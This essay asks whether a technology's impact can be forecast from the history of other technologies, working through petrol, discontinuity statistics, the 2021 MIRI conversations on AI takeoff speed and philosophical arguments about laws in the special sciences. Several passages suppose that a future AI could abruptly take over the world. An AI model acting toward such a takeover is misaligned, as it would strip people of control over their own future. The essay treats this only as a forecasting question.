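# Is the impact of a technology a physical property? Comparing technologies and forecasting the impact of AI

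## What does it mean to ask whether impact is a physical property?

Technological forecasters try to estimate what a new technology will do to the world, and when. They cannot test a machine that does not exist yet, so they usually reason from earlier technologies. For artificial intelligence (AI), the usual comparisons are steam power, electricity, the aeroplane, the computer and the atomic bomb. Some forecasters conclude that AI will start weakly and spread slowly, because the first aeroplane changed little and electricity took decades to change factories.

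That inference treats impact as a property that all technologies have, just as all metals have density. A chemist who has measured the density of fifty metals can put sensible bounds on the density of the next one. Some researchers who work on the risks of AI think a historian who has studied fifty inventions cannot do the same for the impact of the next invention, because impact is not a property of the machine in the way density is a property of a metal. The distinctions behind their objection are easiest to see in an example that doesn't involve AI.

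### Property, capability and impact

A physical property is a quantity that someone can measure on the device itself, such as its speed or the energy it releases per kilogram. A capability is something people can use the device to do, such as cross an ocean, destroy a city, or write a working program. The impact of a technology is the difference it makes to things people care about, compared with what would have happened without it.

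Burning a litre of petrol releases a little over 30 megajoules of energy, whether in 1850 or in 1950. Petrol was barely available in 1850, since EBSCO's *Gasoline Processing and Production* dates the first refineries to 1856, in Poland and Romania, and the first American one to 1861. Even when petrol became available, people had little use for it. Edwin Drake, who dug the first American crude-oil well in 1859, wanted kerosene for lamps and threw the petrol away, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *History of gasoline*. The agency writes that petrol was recognised as a valuable fuel in 1892, because of the automobile. An engineering paper, *How Gasoline Has Changed* (1993), puts the start of commercial development much earlier, no later than 1863, but also gives a late date, 1908, for cars becoming the main consumer.

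By 1920 there were 9 million petrol vehicles on the road. Delivery trucks replaced horse-drawn wagons, firms reached more customers, and employees moved farther from their jobs. WTOP's *Gasoline was the fuel no one wanted until it changed everything* (2026) treats this change as complete by the middle of the century. One historian quoted there attributes part of the Model T's importance to its low weight and its handling of bad roads, so the impact of petrol depended partly on the design of one car.

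The energy in the litre stayed the same while nearly everything around it changed. A little notation makes the point exact. Write *E(f)* for the energy in the fuel *f*; it has one argument. Impact needs a second one, the state of the world *w*:

*I(f, w) = V(w with f) − V(w without f)*

*V* stands for how well things go, by whatever standard people care about. If *f* stays fixed but *w* changes, because people add engines and roads or a rival fuel gets cheaper, *I* changes too.

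The result of that formula depends on what "without" means. If a motorist in 1950 loses one litre of petrol, she buys another at the next pump, so the difference is trivial. If the whole country loses petrol, people must fall back on diesel, electric cars, steam or horses, and the difference is enormous. We can't work out either difference by examining the litre. The better the fallback, the smaller the impact, so an improvement in batteries would lower the impact of petrol even if the petrol stayed the same.

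The thought experiment holds petrol fixed, but real petrol has changed. *How Gasoline Has Changed* traces shifts in its lead content, volatility, sulphur content and antiknock index, which measures how well the fuel resists igniting too early in the cylinder. These are all physical properties, but which properties are worth measuring also depends on the surroundings. A chemist in 1850 had no reason to measure resistance to knocking, because there were no car engines.

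Capability falls somewhere between the other two. Like impact, it depends on other equipment and on know-how, since a litre of petrol can't move a car unless there is a car to put it in, but it depends on much less than impact does. An engineer with the fuel and a car can find out in an afternoon how far the car will go. To find out whether people will move to the suburbs, she would need to know about land prices, road budgets, wages and tastes.

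In practice, there are no sharp boundaries between the three. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-run course of AI, lists measures of progress in cotton ginning (removing the seeds from cotton) in its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. The first is the cotton a gin can process per minute under perfect laboratory conditions. The later measures are the cotton that actual users gin per worker per day, the cost of producing a dollar's worth of ginned cotton, the number of injuries to workers and the value of cotton. The first measure mostly describes the machine, while the value of cotton depends on mills, buyers and competing fibres. A forecaster who knows how fast a gin runs in the laboratory still needs separate data on the value of cotton.

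Impact can involve physical objects, such as engines and roads, even if it is not a physical property. A quantity can also depend on its surroundings and still be predictable. A kilogram of iron weighs less on the Moon than on Earth, but physicists can predict its weight in both places because they know the law that connects weight to mass and gravity. Nobody has a law of that kind for *I(f, w)*. Most of the disagreement is about whether there are looser regularities that are good enough to forecast with.

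### Reference classes, base rates and discontinuities

An insurer who knows only that a new customer is 19 and drives can still set a premium. She looks at other drivers of that age and counts how many made a claim last year. Those drivers are her reference class, the past cases she compares with the new one to forecast it. The share who made a claim is the base rate, which is how often something happened within the class. But the customer belongs to many classes at once. He also lives in a village and owns a small car, and each class may have a different base rate.

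The choice of past cases is far wider with AI. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander mocks the resulting debates, using their old nickname, "reference class tennis". One side compares AI to the Industrial Revolution, which was slow, and the other to the evolution of humans from apes, which was fast. By the end, one side argues that AI will be slow because its metal case makes it like a turtle, and the other that it will be fast because it is dangerous, like a tiger. The problem he is mocking is real, because the method of counting past cases includes no rule for choosing them.

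A discontinuity is a jump in a measured trend. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) measures these jumps in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a measure was at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and a new invention takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress, but only five years passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and a jump of more than 100 years large.

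The size of a discontinuity therefore depends on the earlier pace of progress. If the measure had been rising by 20 units a year, the same leap to 800 would equal ten years of progress in five. That is a discontinuity of five years, which is too small for AI Impacts to report. A large discontinuity can come from a great invention, or from a modest one in a field that had barely been progressing.

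With AI in mind, the group collected past jumps and found some very large ones. It proposes to use their frequency as a baseline for AI, then adjust it in light of evidence about AI itself. Statisticians call such a starting probability a prior, and the choice of prior can matter more than the evidence. For example, one forecaster might start from the record of technology and give AI a 1 in 10 chance of changing the world abruptly. Another might think that record irrelevant and, after considering what AI might be able to do, say 1 in 2. Both then learn something they agree is four times as likely if the change will be abrupt as if it will not. This multiplies each forecaster's odds by four, so the first moves from 1:9 to 4:9, or about 31 per cent, and the second moves from 1:1 to 4:1, or 80 per cent.

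How to forecast AI's impact therefore depends on whether impact behaves alike across technologies. If it does, the first forecaster has a sound starting point and the second has ignored useful data. If it does not, the first forecaster's 1 in 10 is an average over cases that have no bearing on AI, and the forecast has to be based on which tasks AI can do, how reliably, and at what cost. Intermediate positions are also possible, because the record of past technologies can deserve a little weight.

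### The conversations of 2021

The argument took its present form in a series of online chats in September 2021. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, later published the logs almost unedited as the *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*. The participants were MIRI researchers, including co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, and people from other AI safety and forecasting groups, chiefly Paul Christiano, who had earlier worked at OpenAI.

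Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about how abruptly AI would change the world as it approached artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the range of intellectual work people do. Christiano thought developers already had the essential technology in systems such as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and that its impact would grow gradually and predictably as they scaled it up over the coming decades. Yudkowsky thought nobody yet knew how to build AGI, and that once somebody did, it would probably come as a surprise and very quickly become powerful enough to save or destroy the world.

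Another participant, the investor Jaan Tallinn, called the two camps gradualists and catastrophists. Gradualists expect many intermediate steps, each only somewhat better than the last, while catastrophists expect an abrupt change near human-level AI. "Catastrophist" refers to the abruptness of the change and does not imply a forecast of disaster, although Yudkowsky does forecast one. Alexander reports that Christiano, though a gradualist, put the chance of a fast change at about one in three.

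The first round of discussion, on 14 and 15 September, was about a 2018 essay by Christiano. By 23 September the discussion had widened to technological forecasting in general. In that discussion, Rob Bensinger of MIRI objected that human ideas of impact play no role in physics, so we can learn next to nothing about AGI from the record of steam engines and telescopes.

The participants cared about this question for a practical reason. Alexander explains that if change comes gradually, people will see it coming, and they can test systems slightly below human level and win governments' support before the stakes become extreme. If it comes abruptly, any safety measures must be ready beforehand, and their designers will have no chance to learn by trial and error.

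### How large, and how suddenly

Arguments about the impact of AI often confuse how large the impact will be with how suddenly it will come. A technology can be important without causing a sudden jump in the figures. Penicillin is one of the most valuable drugs ever made, yet AI Impacts found no discontinuity of more than ten years in American deaths from syphilis, which penicillin cures. The Eiffel Tower represented a discontinuity of roughly 10,000 years in the height of the tallest structure ever built, but it changed daily life in Paris very little.

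The tower also shows that a jump in a measurement, in this case height, is not necessarily a jump in impact. The slide deck *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* makes a similar distinction for AI. It separates two meanings of "takeoff", the usual word for the passage through human-level AI and beyond. Capabilities takeoff speed is how quickly AI improves during that passage, and impact takeoff speed is how quickly its effect on the world increases.

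A technology's impact can grow faster or slower than its capabilities. Alexander imagines an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. Its rise from 5 to 15 leads to a paper in a third-tier journal, while its rise from 66 to 200 transforms society. The rate of improvement is the same in both years, so a researcher with the right measure would find no discontinuity. A capability can also arrive well before its effects. Yudkowsky expects regulators to keep self-driving cars off the road for years after engineers have made them practical.

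"Gradual" does not mean "slow" either. Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. World output now grows about 2.8 per cent a year, doubling about every 25 years. Even a slow takeoff therefore requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, nearly seven times the present rate. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, a later essay on Alexander's blog, compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski. It reports the researcher Tom Davidson's forecast that AI will take about three years to go from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. One exasperated comment, *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, asks people to say "smooth" and "sharp" instead, because the public will take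 "slow" to mean "far off".

A comment on *A slow takeoff might still look fast* uses arithmetic to show that a small difference can move a forecast from one side of Christiano's test to the other. Suppose AI output adds to human output and triples every year. Total output first doubles within a year when AI output grows from 1 unit, equal to human output, to 3 units, raising the total from 2 to 4. Four years before that doubling began, AI contributed almost nothing and the total was about 1. Total output therefore roughly doubled over those four years, and ordinary growth in human output is enough to carry it past a full doubling, so the takeoff counts as slow.

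If AI output instead quadruples every year, the first one-year doubling of total output begins when AI produces half as much as people do, and takes the total from 1.5 to 3. The total had risen by only about half over the previous four years, so the takeoff counts as fast. AI output grows smoothly in both cases.

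## What is the argument that physics does not care about impact?

Rob Bensinger made the argument in reply to Ajeya Cotra's summary of what she took to be Paul Christiano's view. Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, wrote that new things first appear on a small scale and in poor prototypes, such as the Wright brothers' Flyer of 1903, OpenAI's early language model GPT-1 and DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo. On this view, by the time a technology has a big impact, people have invested in it and researched it heavily, as they did in the decades between the Wrights' first flight at Kitty Hawk and commercial air travel.

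On this view, AI has already had its equivalent of the Wright brothers' first flight. Cotra suggested AlexNet, a neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012. It impressed researchers without changing much else, and the years since correspond to the long improvement of aircraft. She also limited the claim to measures that many people are trying to improve, such as the cost of travelling a mile. Hardly anyone was competing to raise the height a machine could fly, so a sudden jump in height would not count against Christiano's view.

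Both sides agreed that AI would eventually matter enormously. Bensinger asked how the weak start of other technologies could show that the first AGI, and the systems soon after it, would start weakly too.

### The argument in steps

Bensinger gave his answer piecemeal, in messages posted over several days in September 2021. Put in order, it runs roughly as follows:

1. The laws of physics contain no term for impact, which depends on what people care about.
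2. No physical mechanism could therefore make new technologies, simply because they are new, start with a low impact.
3. A prototype has whatever impact follows from the way it works: from flight for an aircraft, from a chain reaction for a nuclear bomb, from general reasoning for an AGI.
4. Technologies that work in unrelated ways therefore tell a forecaster little about one another's impact.
5. General reasoning has little in common with steam engines or telescopes, and a great deal in common with human thought.
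6. So the weak start of steam engines and telescopes cannot justify confidence that the first AGI will start weakly. The forecaster should reason from what people know about general intelligence.

Premise 1 is hard to deny. Premise 3 is too simple because it leaves out the state of the world. The omission matters little for a bomb, because the damage it does to a city doesn't depend on adoption. It matters more for an AI system that has an impact only if customers use it, and less for one that can act without them.

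Bensinger supported premise 4 by comparing two universes, one in which a certain kind of algorithm exists and one in which it doesn't. The algorithm would be unlike any in current use, reason about science as well as a person does, and need only modest computing power. Nobody can change whether such an algorithm exists. Bensinger could see no reason why bridges would be longer or ship sizes would grow faster in one universe than in the other, at least until somebody finds the algorithm. If bridges and ships would look the same in both, nobody can use them to work out which universe we live in.

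To go from even odds that the algorithm exists down to 5 per cent, a forecaster would need the record of bridges and ships to be 19 times as likely in a universe without the algorithm as in one with it. The record is probably not such strong evidence.

Still, the record might be somewhat more likely in one universe than in the other. Bensinger himself suggested a possible link: the world might be hard to master in general, so that bridges and minds both take long effort to build. A record of slow progress would then be some evidence that AGI will come slowly or achieve less. Anyone who uses that link to reach 5 per cent has to explain why it would be so strong.

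### A bomb foretold in 1800

Bensinger's main example was an alien who visits in 1800 and says that entirely new physics will one day let humans build bombs that can level a city. He used the story to ask two separate questions.

On 23 September he asked who would build the first one. Bensinger thought that a lone scientist with a city-destroying bomb in the basement sounds absurd almost entirely because such bombs sound absurd, and the alien has already vouched for their existence. A national project is more likely, since the lone scientist would also need to know something that few others knew and be able to act on it with few resources. But he did not think the difference in probability should be dramatic. The real bomb took a huge national effort because it happened to need rare materials and large plants. If physics had allowed a bomb without them, somebody might have built one quietly,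 much as Andrew Wiles worked in secret for seven years on Fermat's Last Theorem.

This version of the story was a response to Christiano's argument from competition. He expected that where the rewards are large, many people will be searching and will already have found most of the easy breakthroughs. Bensinger answered that even in a perfectly efficient market, investors cannot put a price on a fact about physics that nobody has discovered, including the fact that some very powerful thing is easy to build.

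Two days later he asked how powerful the bomb would be, and whether it might ignite the atmosphere or destroy the Earth in some other way. Somebody in 1800 could have called this very unlikely because the sizes of boats and buildings had never jumped so much. Bensinger thought this would be a mistake, even though the Earth did survive. The bomb's strength depends on physics that the listener has not examined, and the sizes of boats are almost no evidence about it. He allowed that some clue available in 1800 might have justified suspecting that the Earth would be safe, but not claiming it confidently.

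His advice was to think about the physics, but nobody in 1800 knew the physics. Suppose the listener writes down ten possible strengths, each ten times the one before, starting with a bomb that can just level a city. She guesses that the top three would destroy the Earth. If she treats all ten as equally likely, she gives destruction a 30 per cent chance. If she extends the list to twenty strengths and keeps the same threshold for destruction, the chance rises to 65 per cent. She has no basis for deciding where the list should end, so she can't justify 65 per cent any more than 5 per cent.

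A forecaster therefore needs some knowledge of the mechanism before she can use the argument to get a number, though Bensinger didn't think she needed much. Even a little physics reasoning, with a lot of uncertainty attached, seemed to him far more useful than general lessons about how rarely people make great leaps of insight. For AI, the equivalent would be some understanding of how current systems think and how that compares with human thought. He said he could follow the reasoning of someone who had studied GPT-3's behaviour and concluded that it was already doing what human brains do, on a smaller scale, or of Christiano, if Christiano's confidence came from knowing the route to AGI. Bensinger doubted that anyone knew the route, but he didn't object to that form of argument.

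By mentioning new physics, the alien warns its listeners that old explosives may be a poor guide. Nobody has given forecasters of AI an equally reliable warning, as Rohin Shah, another participant, stressed in his reply.

### The bookshop

Bensinger's second illustration was about base rates. A woman in a bookshop worries that it won't have the book she wants, because most shops don't sell books. She already knows she is in a bookshop, so the figure for shops in general shouldn't worry her. Similarly, he argued, once a forecaster knows that a technology is something like a new kind of human, the share of all technologies that took over the world is no longer relevant.

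Some invented numbers show why this is sound. Suppose a city has 1,000 shops, including 10 bookshops, and the only shops that stock the title are 6 of the bookshops. The chance of finding it is 0.6 per cent in a randomly chosen shop and 60 per cent in a randomly chosen bookshop. The right answer for the woman is 60 per cent, rather than something in between, because once she knows the shop is a bookshop, the figure for all shops gives her no further information.

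Now suppose that it is dark and she can't be sure what kind of shop she has entered. She makes out a sign of a kind found in nine out of ten bookshops and one out of ten other shops. Before she saw it, the odds that she was in a bookshop were 1 to 99. The sign multiplies those odds by nine, which raises them to 1 to 11, a probability of about 8 per cent. Her chance of finding the book is then about 5 per cent. She again needs the figure for shops in general, because she can't work out how likely it is that she is in a bookshop from the sign alone.

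Whether the comparison helps Bensinger depends on which of these situations an AI forecaster is in. If she knows that the next system will reason as generally as a person, she doesn't need to consider telescopes. If she has only seen signs of this, such as a language model that writes surprisingly good prose, the record of technologies that looked revolutionary but weren't is still relevant to how seriously she should take those signs.

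The woman with good eyesight also uses base rates. She has replaced a broad reference class with a narrow one, which contains ten shops that somebody could check. The corresponding class for AGI is beings with general intelligence, which has one known member.

### Humans as the starting point

Bensinger relied heavily on that one member. He said his thinking about AGI was explicitly anchored on humans, not on mysterious new physics. Something happened to our ancestors that later let people do biochemistry, materials science and particle physics, although the ancestral environment required none of these. He used "AGI" for AI that can generalise in a similar way. General intelligence of this kind had, in his phrase, already taken over the world once.

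He compared this with coffee. It would be absurd to expect a coffee start-up to take over the world, because no drink has ever come close and it is hard to imagine how one could. Neither reason applies to general intelligence. Someone who knew only about the human case, and hadn't thought further, should not find it absurd that machines might do the same.

He did not claim that such upheavals are common in history. He guessed that everyone in the discussion, himself included, saw history as more like a well-designed game, in which players advance one level at a time, than like a series of cheat codes that each make the finder invincible until others start using it too. He also accepted that AGI, unlike early humans, will arrive in a world that already has science and civilisation. He thought this was a reason to expect less of AGI, but not a strong enough one to dismiss a takeover.

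The human case best supports a claim about the size of the impact, which Christiano already accepted. The dispute was over whether the first AGI would have a large impact at once, and our species' present dominance is little evidence either way without a separate account of how quickly it came about. We also can't estimate a frequency from a single case. The human case shows that general intelligence can transform the world, so the possibility isn't absurd, but it doesn't make a sudden transformation likely.

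Bensinger was arguing only for that. He said he would not be confused by someone who thought Yudkowsky far too confident but still gave a 25 per cent chance to a future like the one Yudkowsky expected. He was confused by the step from "AI research is a fairly efficient field" to "AGI out of the blue gets 5 per cent". Someone can accept every premise on the list and still think the first AGI will probably start out weak.

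### Poor compared with what?

Bensinger conceded that the first AGI systems will be poor compared with later ones. But he thought Cotra's summary should add that, for the arrival of AGI to be a minor event, the first AGI must also be fairly unimpressive at thinking compared with the non-AGI systems that came just before it.

A prototype can do something new and still be less useful than existing technology. The Wright Flyer did something that no earlier powered machine had done, although it was far less capable than any later airliner. For travel between towns, it was much worse than a train.

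The best evidence for the prototype claim comes from Korzekwa (2022), *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, which grew out of AI Impacts' work on discontinuities. He reports that the first version of a new technology almost always has very little practical value. The first ship to cross the Atlantic under steam was slower than a fast sailing ship. The first transatlantic telegraph cable took a whole day to send a message about as long as two tweets, and it failed permanently after three weeks. It was much worse than later cables, though still much faster than sending a message by ship. The first apparatus for purifying penicillin did not produce enough to save the first patient.

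Korzekwa also suggests why prototypes might disappoint. Engineers who want to reach a milestone concentrate on the one or two qualities it requires and sacrifice the rest. Flying a First World War bomber across the ocean required range, so engineers could give up its ability to carry bombs. Theodore Maiman won the race to build a laser while his rivals were struggling with designs that had clearer practical uses. Designers' habits can therefore make prototypes disappoint even though no law of physics requires it. Premise 2 has a gap because Bensinger asked for a physical mechanism, which leaves out mechanisms of this kind.

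The same habits could easily affect AI. The first developers to achieve general reasoning might do it by using an enormous amount of computing power on each answer, or by accepting frequent errors. Such a system could be a scientific landmark and still do little useful work until somebody made it cheaper to run or more reliable.

But the pattern depends on what the builders want. The clearest exception Korzekwa knows of is the first nuclear weapon, whose makers needed something usable in war and solved many practical problems before their first test. He says the same could happen with AI. If an important capability came from a multi-billion-dollar effort, such as one by a state, its first version could already be a major global risk. He is cautious about the patterns in general, since his examples mostly began as candidates for discontinuities and so are not a fair sample. He puts the chance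 that at least one of his four patterns is mostly wrong at roughly 50 per cent.

Another of those patterns is that progress often speeds up after the first version, which makes poor prototypes less reassuring for a gradualist. The first laser, in 1960, did not make a spot bright enough to photograph for publication, but surgeons were using lasers successfully on eyes within 18 months. The highest intensity available from artificial light had been doubling about every ten years before 1945, but after the laser it doubled about every six months for more than fifteen years. Bensinger had asked about the first AGI and its first successors, and a weak first system offers little protection if a strong one follows in a year and a half.

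### Is history irrelevant, or only outweighed?

On a strong reading, the argument implies that the history of other technologies is almost irrelevant to AGI, however little the forecaster knows about AI. On a weaker reading, history is a sensible place to start, but knowledge of how AI works outweighs it.

Much of Bensinger's wording sounds strong. He advised forecasters to spend "little or no time" on the first steam engine or the first telescope, and he called the record of boats and buildings a "negligible input" to the question about the bomb. Yudkowsky, who endorsed several of these messages, went further, writing that he didn't think bridge lengths or atomic weapons had anything to do with the matter and that he discussed them only because his opponents did. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* puts his view more mildly, describing him as "much less impressed by the history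 of previous technologies" than Christiano.

Bensinger's concessions fit the weak reading better. He agreed that a technology drawn at random from history would probably have a low impact, which makes history the right guide for someone who knows nothing else about the case. He called ten thousand examples of gradual progress in other fields a "tiny update", which is still more than zero. When Shah suggested that some unknown cause might keep new discoveries from having an immediate impact, Bensinger accepted the reasoning as valid and doubted only that it was strong enough. He also limited his objection to using the history of technology to the case in which AI is like the bomb of 1800. Perhaps it is not, he wrote, because we can already see that current systems are basically scaled-down humans.

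The text supports the weak reading, although Bensinger himself gave history very little weight in the case of AGI. The premises also support only the weak reading, since technologies that work differently may still share designers, budgets and working habits.

The weak reading leaves a practical problem because informed people disagreed about the mechanism. Christiano thought that GPT-3 already contained the essential technology, and Yudkowsky did not. A forecaster who can't settle that dispute has no agreed mechanism to use instead of history. Suppose she thinks older technologies are as likely as not to be a fair guide to AI, and would give sudden high impact a 5 per cent chance if they are and a 40 per cent chance if they are not. Her forecast is then 22.5 per cent, more than four times the figure that confused Bensinger but still well below even odds.

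## Can there be regularities about impact even if it is not physical?

A forecaster who gives any weight to the history of technology needs a reason to think that AI has something in common with steam engines. Bensinger's opponents offered several reasons in 2021, without claiming that impact was a physical property. Most of these reasons concerned the people who invent, finance and forecast technologies, who may behave similarly whatever the technology.

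### Shah's unknown cause

Rohin Shah, who worked on AI safety at DeepMind, asked the others to take as given that in a great many fields, people very rarely discover a fact that has an immediate impact. He said we could treat each field as a separate case, because no common process generates the facts of chemistry and shipbuilding or determines how hard they are to find. Or we could suppose that some cause not yet identified makes immediate impact rare in every field. Shah found the second reaction reasonable. He argued that there is so much we don't know that one more unknown is not a lot to assume, and that we should expect the pattern to continue until we learn otherwise.

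People often rely on regularities they can't explain. Captains used tables of high water at London Bridge centuries before Newton explained the tides. But the tables were little use in a distant harbour, and without a theory of tides, captains couldn't tell how far to trust them elsewhere. Shah's proposal has the same weakness, because we can't check whether the cause of a regularity also applies to AI if we don't know what the cause is.

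Shah illustrated his method with a random sentence generator whose first sensible claim is that Alice has a fake skeleton hidden in her home. We know only that Alice is a real person living in the United States. Shah would put the chance that the claim is true below 10 per cent, and would bet at ten to one with anyone who knew no more than he did. He specified a random generator because a claim from Alice's neighbour would itself be evidence.

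Shah could justify his low figure only by pointing to all the other people he had met who had no such skeleton. He accepted that to find out about Alice we should study Alice, not Bob and Carol, but the low figure is still right for anyone who hasn't studied her yet. He would raise it modestly if he learned that she loved Halloween, and a lot if he learned that she ran a haunted house every year.

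For AI, Shah started from about 5 per cent. He supposed for the sake of argument, without drawing on data, that 1 technology in 20 had made a sudden jump in something people care about. In 1800, he would have started from the same figure for the chance that the alien's bomb would destroy the Earth, and then raised it on hearing about the "totally new physics". He agreed that such a detail makes a reference class harder to use, but he would not have thrown the class out entirely.

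Shah knew of no comparable detail about AI. He asked why the first AI system to match a person should be special, when nobody expects anything special to happen the first time a bridge is longer than ten metres or a conventional bomb can demolish a football stadium. He also warned that wording can mislead. If the alien says the bomb works like the Sun, its listeners will become more alarmed partly because it chose to mention this. He thought the phrase "processes like those in the human brain" has a similar effect on people thinking about AI.

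Bensinger found the argument valid but too weak. If AGI was going to have a long chain of slightly weaker predecessors, he expected the reasons to come from computer science and the study of human thought. Shah thought this demanded too much. He was setting a starting estimate, which details about AI could change radically, and did not claim to have justified a conclusion.

By the end of the exchange, they disagreed less than this suggests. Shah said he agreed with Bensinger's last message about the bomb, but he still doubted that AGI would involve anything like new physics, especially if it arrived soon.

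### Work, rewards and insight

Christiano had two causes in mind. Making something valuable generally takes a lot of work, which he called a strong empirical fact about technology. Larger returns also usually draw more workers, which he called a slightly weaker fact about sociology. He thought either would make a small idea less likely to have a big impact suddenly. The first means the idea will need years of development, and the second means other people have probably already tried the easy ideas.

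Christiano expected the pattern to be extremely regular in big industries such as semiconductors and machine learning, because so many people had been looking for improvements. New approaches still appear, but he thought they usually start out worse than the existing ones. In an important field, people notice a promising approach and invest heavily in it well before it overtakes the old one, so an observer can usually plot plenty of data on both before that happens.

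Yudkowsky agreed that valuable things often take a lot of work, but said that Christiano's argument also required that AGI would cost something like $100 billion, that several groups would spend $10 billion first, and that $10 billion would already buy much of the benefit. Yudkowsky thought that 20 or 200 people were sometimes enough, and that a group of core researchers often gains little from growing beyond about 50.

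The claim that $10 billion buys much of the benefit is the weak point in the argument from work. Builders may spend five years on a bridge, but no traffic crosses until they finish the last span, so gradual work can produce a sudden benefit. With a road, drivers can use the finished part while the rest is being built. A forecaster has to know something about AGI to tell whether it is more like a bridge or a road.

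In a discussion of the published logs, a critic raised a different difficulty with the argument from rewards. Whether a field is crowded depends on where we draw its boundary. When the Wright brothers began, few people were working on heavier-than-air machines, but more were working on flight as a whole, which included balloons and airships. If a small team made a sudden leap in AI, a gradualist could say afterwards that the team's technique had been an uncrowded field of its own. One reply was that progress should look jumpier in a narrow field and smoother in a broad one, where many small jumps average out. That is sensible, but a forecaster still has to choose the boundary before she sees the result.

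Yudkowsky had a similar complaint about gradualism in general. He compared it to a rule that a coin always lands heads on "Heady" occasions, where people decide which occasions are Heady partly by checking how the coin landed.

Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, agreed that claims about how AI thinks should count for more than historical examples, but he thought Bensinger was underrating the examples. He said we can learn from them about similarities between fields, human effort and insight, and the biases of forecasters. He found Bensinger's case against similarities between fields fairly compelling, though he wondered whether there were deep similarities that nobody understood yet. The laws of statistics, for instance, apply in many fields.

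Ngo argued that if great leaps of insight have historically been rare, and some path to AGI doesn't need one, people are more likely to take that path. He also argued that if people have usually exaggerated how much new technologies differ from old ones, they may have the same bias about AGI.

Bensinger returned to the bomb of 1800, saying that we would learn almost nothing about its power from knowing whether the path to it was easy or required great insight. He also wasn't sure that people are biased toward overrating prototypes.

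The reply is right about the bomb's power, but Ngo's point was about which path people take. The path depends on researchers as well as physics, and it affects how suddenly AGI arrives. A path made of small steps is likely to pass through many systems that are nearly as good as the final one. The record of human insight can therefore help us forecast how people will reach AGI, even if we can't use it to predict what AGI will be able to do.

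### What about all the other bold claims?

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, has to judge many ambitious claims. He didn't see how he could assign a probability above 5 per cent to the sort of jump that Bensinger and Yudkowsky described without doing the same for the claims of countless start-ups that say they are about to revolutionise their industries. Those claims also sound plausible in detail and depend on facts about some part of the physical world.

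Karnofsky was thinking of the investor Peter Thiel, who had made a great deal of money but had also backed many companies that worked on physical products and told ambitious stories about what they might do. As far as Karnofsky knew, none had come close to doing it, though some had made money by doing something far less exciting.

We can use this to test a forecaster's habits. If she gives each of 100 such companies a 5 per cent chance of fulfilling its vision, she should expect about five successes. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of no successes is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent, so a hundred failures would be strong evidence that her method overestimates the chances. With only 30 companies, the chance of no successes is about 21 per cent, so thirty failures would be much weaker evidence. Karnofsky gave an impression, not a count, so it is hard to say how much his example proves.

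Bensinger's side can answer that general intelligence already exists in humans, while many start-ups are attempting things that nobody has ever seen work. This helps, but less than it might seem to. The Sun proves that fusion releases enormous amounts of energy, but an investor can't learn from it whether or when a particular company will sell fusion electricity at a reasonable price. Similarly, humans show that general intelligence is possible, but not whether or when a particular AI project will achieve it at a reasonable price.

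Karnofsky did not extend his doubts to the idea that AI might one day take over the world. He thought he had good reasons, specific to AI, to take that idea seriously, but he had no such reason to expect the sudden jump.

### Money and jade

Philosophers of science have an older version of this dispute, over whether there can be laws about categories that are not part of physics. In *Special Sciences*, Jerry Fodor (1974) argued that there can, using money as his main example.

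According to Gresham's law, bad money drives out good. If a government gives two coins the same face value but one contains more silver, people will spend the poor coin and keep the good one. Fodor used the law as an example without insisting that it was true, and said that any true generalisation in economics would serve. People have paid each other with strings of wampum (shell beads), with dollar bills and by signing cheques. Every payment obeys the laws of physics, but payments have nothing interesting in common as physical events. Fodor thought it would be "an accident on a cosmic scale" if they matched some category in physics. Economists can still make useful generalisations about them.

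Bensinger's first premise, that the laws of physics contain no term for impact, is true, but it doesn't rule out regularities about impact. The laws of physics contain no term for money either, yet Gresham's law is a regularity about money, and its mechanism is that people prefer to keep the more valuable coin. Bensinger's argument therefore depends on his further claim that no mechanism could produce regularities about impact.

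Fodor also explained why generalisations of this kind have exceptions. Suppose economists find that situations of type *S₁* bring about situations of type *S₂*. An *S₁* situation may take any of the physical forms *P₁*, *P₂*, *P₃* and so on. Under the laws of physics, most of these forms lead to something that counts as *S₂*. If one of them doesn't, the economists' rule has an exception, although no law of physics has failed.

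Fodor's scheme fits inventions, though he was not writing about them. Let *S₁* be the first working version of a new technology, and let *S₂* be a few years in which the world changes little. *S₂* followed the Wright Flyer and the first transatlantic telegraph cable, but not the first atomic bomb. Despite that exception, "first versions change the world little" could be a good rule, and Shah could take his starting figure from it. A forecaster would have to study how AGI works, as Bensinger recommended, to find out in advance whether it will be an exception.

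Other classes support no generalisations at all. Fodor's example was the class of things that somebody has transported to within three miles of the Eiffel Tower. Its members are easy to identify, but no science has a law about them. Fodor offered no general method for telling such a class from a useful one. *Why is there Anything Except Physics* (Loewer, 2019) quotes a later paper in which he left it to God to decide whether there are laws about pains.

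Jaegwon Kim's *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction* (1992) describes a class that seems useful but isn't. Jade is the common name for two minerals with different molecular structures, jadeite and nephrite. People might examine millions of pieces of jade, find that every one is green, and be confident that the next will be too. If they then learned from their records that every piece was jadeite, they would still have excellent evidence that jadeite is green, but none about nephrite.

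Kim objected to mixed classes only when their members are so different that we can't learn about some by studying others. We can divide emeralds into African and non-African ones and still learn about either group from the other, because they are alike in the ways that matter.

A class of "high-impact technologies" might well have this problem, because its members share only an effect. In *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back*, Ned Block (1996) uses sleeping drugs to explain Kim's position. Secobarbital and diazepam both put people to sleep, but they are different chemicals and act in different ways. If tests showed that secobarbital causes cancer, that would be no reason to think diazepam does.

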